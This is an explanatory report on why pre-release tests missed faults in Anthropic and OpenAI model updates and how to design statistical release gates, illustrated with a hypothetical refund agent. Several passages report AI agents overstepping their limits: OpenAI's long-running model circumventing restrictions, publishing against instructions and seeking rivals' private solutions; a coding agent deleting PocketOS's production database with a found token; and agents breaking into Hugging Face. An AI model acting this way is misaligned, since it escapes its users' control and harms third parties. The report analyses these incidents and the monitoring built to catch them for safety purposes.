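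Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The third change, on 16 April, was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations it chose. During the later investigation, staff used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance. The same drop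 in two models is more convincing, although quirks of that evaluation may have affected both results. Removing one sentence also took little effort, so Anthropic did not need conclusive evidence.

Since the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the product.

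Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers receive. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change. The gradual rollouts it promised could help most if each change has its own control group. If some users had kept the old prompt in April, Anthropic could have compared them directly with users who had the word limits, whatever else changed that month.

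### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a narrower failure with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company first gave the model to a limited group of its own staff and monitored its use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model then took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue.

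In an internal test of the model's research ability, the user told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions called for a public submission, and the model made one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it in their entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem.

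Task length helps to explain why the evaluations missed this behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action in each hour of work. Such an action would then appear in about one in 6,000 ten-minute tests, but in nearly 10% of 100-hour tasks. The real difference may be larger, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. The failure rate per run on short tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on long ones. The retailer would face this problem if an update let its refund agent pursue a disputed claim for several weeks.

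A long series of actions can cause harm even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's earlier controls mostly judged actions one at a time. After pausing access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole series and can stop the session until the user has checked it. It also wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

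OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It has not published how long the first period of use or the pause lasted.

These results are encouraging but hard to quantify. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards caught. It also designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents, so they may work less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions in a replay. If it would misbehave in only half of the replays without the new safeguards, one replay without misbehaviour is little evidence that the safeguards work. Readers also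 cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from several weeks without a serious case unless OpenAI publishes the number of sessions.

One action that OpenAI rated low in severity was an attempt to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine. The command timed out before it could run. The rating may be reasonable, since the damage would have been limited to that machine, but a release test should count such attempts even when they fail by luck. If the refund agent tries to pay the wrong account while the payment service happens to be down, the retailer should still count it as a wrong payment.

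### Why the tests missed these faults

The table gives the main reason testing failed to stop each fault. Dates run from the fault's first release to the last published fix or rollback.

| Fault | In use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24–29 April 2025 | Nothing measured it, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August–18 September 2025 | Serving fault outside the model |
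| Stray characters in Claude's replies | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Serving fault outside the model |
| Wrong tokens caused by the compiler fault | Late August–12 September 2025 | Serving fault outside the model |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Anthropic measured a loss and accepted it |
| Lost reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Tests unlike real use |
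| Word limits in Claude Code's prompt | 16–20 April 2026 | Nothing in the first set of evaluations revealed the loss |
| Unwanted actions by OpenAI's long-running model | Dates not published | Tests unlike real use |

Some faults had more than one cause. Anthropic's routing error, for example, was a serving fault, but the company's evaluations also differed from real use if they bypassed the live routing system. Among Anthropic's faults, the lower reasoning effort comes closest to an overruled warning, although the company had a sensible reason for the change and told users about it.

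Too few runs may have contributed to several of the faults in the table, though it was not the main cause of any. Neither company published how many runs its tests used, so outsiders can't calculate how small a regression the tests could have detected. Anthropic admitted that its 2025 evaluations were noisy, which suggests that some were too small to detect the faults it faced. More runs of the first evaluations might also have revealed the effect of the word limits.

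Running the same tests ten times as often would have helped very little with most of the other faults. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to repeat, and Anthropic already knew that lower effort reduced intelligence.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases can't show how often an update that passes its tests will fail in use. Both companies chose what to publish, and the accounts of GPT-4o, Claude and Claude Code followed problems that users had noticed. Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of updates that passed and worked well, or of bad updates that a test stopped, and they can't report faults that nobody noticed.

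Even a complete record for one model would be too short to show how often updates fail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the sycophantic version was one of them and the other four were sound, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The evidence is weaker than even that range suggests, because GPT-4o attracted attention after one of its updates failed.

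Companies may also leave out details that would help other teams. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations involved and gives less detail about each case, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the missing detail makes it harder for another team to build a test for the same failure.

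## Turning the evidence into a rule for shipping

When a team writes a release gate, it can decide how to handle conflicting evidence before anyone knows which choice would let the update through. GPT-4o had such a conflict, with testers who had doubts and good A/B results.

Schultzberg and colleagues call this a decision rule and say it should state what the company will do after every possible combination of results. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can control the chance of shipping a bad change, and teams may end up with different standards. Besides success and guardrail metrics, Spotify checks whether any metric declined significantly, including those the team hoped to improve. It also checks whether the experiment itself worked, for example whether each group received its planned share of users. If the refund agent's canary is meant to handle 2,000 sessions in a month but handles 2,300,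 the routing is almost certainly faulty, and the retailer should not trust the comparison.

### What to write down beforehand

A gate for an agent should record:

- the exact version under test, which according to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as its software
- each measure, with its grader, its margin or limit, and the number of runs
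- what happens after each result, including an inconclusive one
- who may override the outcome
- which later changes require a new test

An inconclusive result should normally mean holding the update. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. A hold needs a next step and a deadline, or impatience will tend to turn it into a release. The retailer could allow one more test of a fixed size, provided it accounted for that second chance when it set the error rates.

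Anyone on duty should be able to stop a release, but only a named manager outside the development team should be able to override the gate to ship an update, and only after giving a written reason. Some failures should not be open to override. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, lets a team decide whether most failed checks block a release, go to a person for review or only appear in the report. But a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, blocks the release regardless of the team's settings.

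Any change to the agent, including one the provider makes to the model, creates a new candidate. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place until an unannounced model update cuts this to 71%, which the team discovers from complaints. About 35 runs before the change and 35 after it would reveal a drop that large 80% of the time, so a daily check would cost less than $20. That check would miss smaller drops, so the retailer should also use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and put any announced replacement through the whole gate. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports similar advice from technology managers.

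### Setting the margin and the limit

The retailer should use a non-inferiority margin for ordinary failures, because it already copes with 20,000 a month and mainly wants to avoid many more. It should set an upper bound for wrong refunds. It can base both figures on what the update is worth.

Suppose the candidate can read photographs of receipts, so the retailer no longer pays an outside service $0.16 a session. This saves $32,000 a month, so each month's delay costs that much. An ordinary failure costs $4 in staff time, and a wrong refund does $500 of damage on average. The retailer is willing to risk $24,000 of the monthly saving on extra ordinary failures and $8,000 on extra wrong refunds.

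The $24,000 would cover 6,000 more ordinary failures, which gives a margin of 3 percentage points. For wrong refunds, the calculation is:

tolerable rate = r + S ÷ (V × D)

Here r is the incumbent's rate, S is the monthly amount at risk, V is the number of sessions and D is the damage per wrong refund. If r is 0.2 in 10,000, the tolerable rate is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 in 10,000. A candidate at both limits would use up the whole saving, so the retailer would gain nothing by shipping it.

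The answer depends on whose losses the retailer counts. If customers' lost time and distress bring the damage to $1,000 per wrong refund, the tolerable rate falls to 0.6 in 10,000, and a test that allows no failures needs about 50,000 runs instead of 30,000.

The cost of delay also helps decide how many wrong refunds the test should allow. Suppose failing the test means two months of repairs and retesting, at a cost of $64,000. If the candidate is as safe as the incumbent, allowing one wrong refund instead of none raises its chance of passing from 55% to 75%. That increase is worth about $13,000, and the extra runs it requires cost $8,700. Allowing a second wrong refund would cost another $7,800 and be worth only about $7,000, so the retailer should allow one.

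### Limits that replace test runs

No practical number of test runs can show that an agent will never take an action that would be ruinous even once. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When its credentials did not match, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the production database would have been safe.

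The retailer can test limits like these as it would test ordinary software. A tester uses the agent's credentials to request a refund above the ceiling, a second refund on the same order and the deletion of a customer's record. The system must refuse all three. Because fixed code enforces the limits, not a language model, a few such tests are better evidence than any number of agent runs the retailer could afford.

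Limits can also reduce the testing needed for less serious harms. Suppose the payment tool refuses any refund above $50 unless a member of staff approves it. Before the cap, a wrong refund cost an average of $450 in misdirected money, because some were for expensive computers, plus $50 in staff time. With the cap, it costs at most $100. The retailer was prepared to accept 20 wrong refunds a month, or $10,000 of damage, and can now accept 100 for the same amount.

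| | No cap | $50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per wrong refund | $500 | $100 |
| Tolerable rate | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Runs with no wrong refund allowed | 30,000 ($15,000) | 6,000 ($3,000) |
| Runs with one allowed | 47,500 ($23,750) | 9,500 ($4,750) |

The number of runs needed falls in proportion to the damage. But with the cap, the retailer has to keep paying for approvals. If a fifth of sessions need approval, at $0.50 each, that comes to $20,000 a month at full traffic, slightly more than the $19,000 the retailer saves on a test that allows one wrong refund. At a 1% share of traffic, approvals cost only $200 a month, so the cap makes sense for protecting a canary but not as a permanent way to avoid the longer test. The retailer may also object to five times as many customers losing money, even if each loses less.

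A cap on single refunds does not limit the total, since an agent could split a $400 refund into eight or pay the same $50 a thousand times. The payment tool also needs ceilings per order and per day. A 1% canary handles about 67 sessions a day, so with the $50 cap its unapproved refunds should total no more than about $3,350. A daily ceiling of $4,000 would rarely block legitimate refunds, and it would limit each day's unapproved refunds to that amount however the agent failed.

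OpenAI also limited access when it could not clear all of a model's capabilities. After Astra reached the critical cybersecurity threshold, the company planned a broad release but at first restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### A worked decision

The retailer writes the following gate before testing its candidate.

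| Failure | Evidence required before the canary | Rule for the 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 95% confidence that success is no more than 3 points below the incumbent's | Same margin |
| Wrong refunds | At most one in 47,500 runs | None: expand. One: hold and investigate. Two: roll back |
| Catastrophic actions | The system refuses every forbidden action | Any attempt: roll back |

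If a wrong refund comes from a kind of session missing from the test set, the gate also requires the retailer to test that kind separately before expanding the canary.

The candidate runs 47,500 recorded sessions and the incumbent runs 1,000, at a total cost of $24,250. The incumbent succeeds in 90.0% of its runs and the candidate in 89.5%. After allowing for chance, the candidate is at most about 2.1 percentage points worse, which is within the margin. It makes one wrong refund, so the upper bound on its wrong-refund rate is just under 1 in 10,000. The payment tool and the database block every forbidden action. The candidate is therefore released to 1% of traffic, with the $50 cap in place.

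The canary handles 2,000 sessions in 30 days. Its success rate is 89.0%, which is within the allowed margin of the control group's 90.0%. But it sends one $38 refund to the wrong account, so the outcome is to hold the release.

The one wrong refund in 2,000 sessions suggests that live sessions may be riskier than the test set, because at the rate seen in the test runs, the chance of at least one was only about 4%. A manager might well want to ignore it, since the mistake cost less than $100 and each month of delay costs $32,000. Such a mistake would also happen fairly often by luck, as a candidate exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of making at least one in 2,000 sessions.

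Staff read the trajectory and find that the customer was returning a gift and the agent paid the wrong one of the two people connected with the order. The test set contained no gift orders, because a privacy filter had removed every record with two customers' details. Gift orders make up 1% of live sessions, so the retailer prepares 300 of them and runs each once. The agent pays the wrong person in 12 of the 300 runs.

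That is a failure rate of 4%, and the low end of the estimate is about 2.3%. Gift orders alone would produce about 4 wrong refunds per 10,000 sessions, and probably at least 2.3. Both figures are above the limit for all sessions together, so the retailer rejects the candidate. At full traffic without the cap, 80 wrong refunds a month would do $40,000 of damage, compared with $2,000 for the incumbent. The extra $38,000 is more than the $32,000 saving.

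The retailer still has an inexpensive option. If the order database reliably marks gift orders, the controlling code can send them to staff before they reach the agent, at a cost of about $8,000 a month for 2,000 sessions. The agent would be unchanged for the remaining sessions, which are the kind the 47,500 runs covered, so those results would still apply. The retailer would need to test the new routing and repeat the canary. Rewriting the prompt to handle gifts better would also require repeating the large test.

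### A gate with promote, hold and rollback

Published gates are usually simpler than this one. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating agents, which was not yet in use by customers. The gate has five requirements:

- Task success must be at least 80%.
- The assistant must keep the context of a conversation in at least 90% of the relevant tests.
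- The slowest 5% of responses must begin at no more than 15 seconds.
- The assistant must pass at least 95% of safety tests.
- At least 80% of answers that depend on retrieved information must cite a source.

A version is promoted if it meets every target and rolled back if any result is below 70% of its target. Otherwise, it is held while engineers investigate.

Over four weeks in which the team made more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times, resulting in 36 promotions, 2 rollbacks and no holds. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source. Maiorano reports that both versions would have passed without the citation check, so the check affected the outcome, but the gate's own criteria determined which failures counted as severe. No promoted version later triggered a rollback, but this is also weak evidence because it refers to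 later runs of the same gate, not to use by customers.

The targets make no allowance for chance and would miss large regressions. The success rate was about 92–95% before the study. If it fell from 95% to 85%, failures would triple, but a version tested on 106 tasks would still reach the 80% target about 94% of the time. The safety rule is even less suitable for a payment agent, because it promotes a version that fails 1 safety test in 20.

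Two people judged 60 of the assistant's responses without knowing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on 67% of them and the other on 63%, and the second figure is no better than chance. Some disagreement is reasonable because 16 of the 20 responses the gate rejected were too slow, and the judges could not see response times. But a model grader found faults, including invented product features, in 9 of the 40 responses the gate accepted.

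The published pseudocode mistakenly treats a low number as bad for every measure, so it would roll back a version for responding quickly. The real gate must work differently, since it promoted a version with a response time of 8 seconds. A team that copies the pseudocode would find the mistake by testing the gate with one good result and one bad one.

A follow-up on the same assistant, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), describes three sets of tests, each with its own verdict. A single "rollback" blocks the release, and all three verdicts must be "promote" before it can proceed. So far only the first set works as an automatic gate, and people weigh the results of the other two.

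*AgentDevel* (2026) bases its gate on which tasks switch between passing and failing. This helps a team find what an update broke, but many switches happen by chance, since two runs of an unchanged agent often differ. *AgentDevel* also applies its gate to the tasks used in development and saves a separate set for one final measurement. A release decision should be based on the results from that separate set.

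### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal version of the same idea. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new authorisation for a significant change. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a device that uses AI can describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

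- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The current version, which the FDA issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

If a change fails its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record it and leave the device unchanged. The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The same rule would suit agents, because an agent that fails a test can easily pass it on a rerun. The FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed.

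An outsider approves the rule and can enforce it, which is the main difference from an ordinary release gate. A maker that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law, while a retailer's manager can usually rewrite the gate. The retailer could imitate this by having its finance department or an auditor approve the gate and any exceptions.

The plan also has to describe specific changes that the maker can test. For the refund agent, it might cover new product categories or clearer wording. "Whatever model our provider offers next" would be too vague, and a higher refund cap would change the damage that the limit is based on. The retailer should treat both as new applications.

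### The dispute over limited release

Even a good gate can only test for failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers should combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. It reports that improving its long-running model's results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures for the improvement. This result is a stronger argument for limited release than the imperfection of testing, because it means that developers can use incidents from a limited release to improve the next test.

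Critics object that the developer gains the knowledge while other people bear the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives as they race toward superintelligence. It also reports the argument that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company under such pressure may expand a limited release before learning enough from it.

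Restricting a system to certain users also does not prevent it from affecting other people. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project. The people who ran Hugging Face and the open-source project had not agreed to take part in a limited release.

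The objection is much weaker for the refund agent. Even if wrong refunds occurred at ten times the limit, a month at 1% of traffic would produce about two, and the retailer can find the customers and repay them. It can also hold payments for a day and keep the $50 cap. These measures move most of the cost from customers to the retailer, which chose to take the risk. They would not help someone whose private data the agent had sent to a stranger, so the retailer should block that action before exposing any customer to the candidate.

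In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Although the sources are anonymous and their views are not measurements of a failure rate, they are close to the evidence.

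Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's account, neither company said what results would be enough to end a hold.
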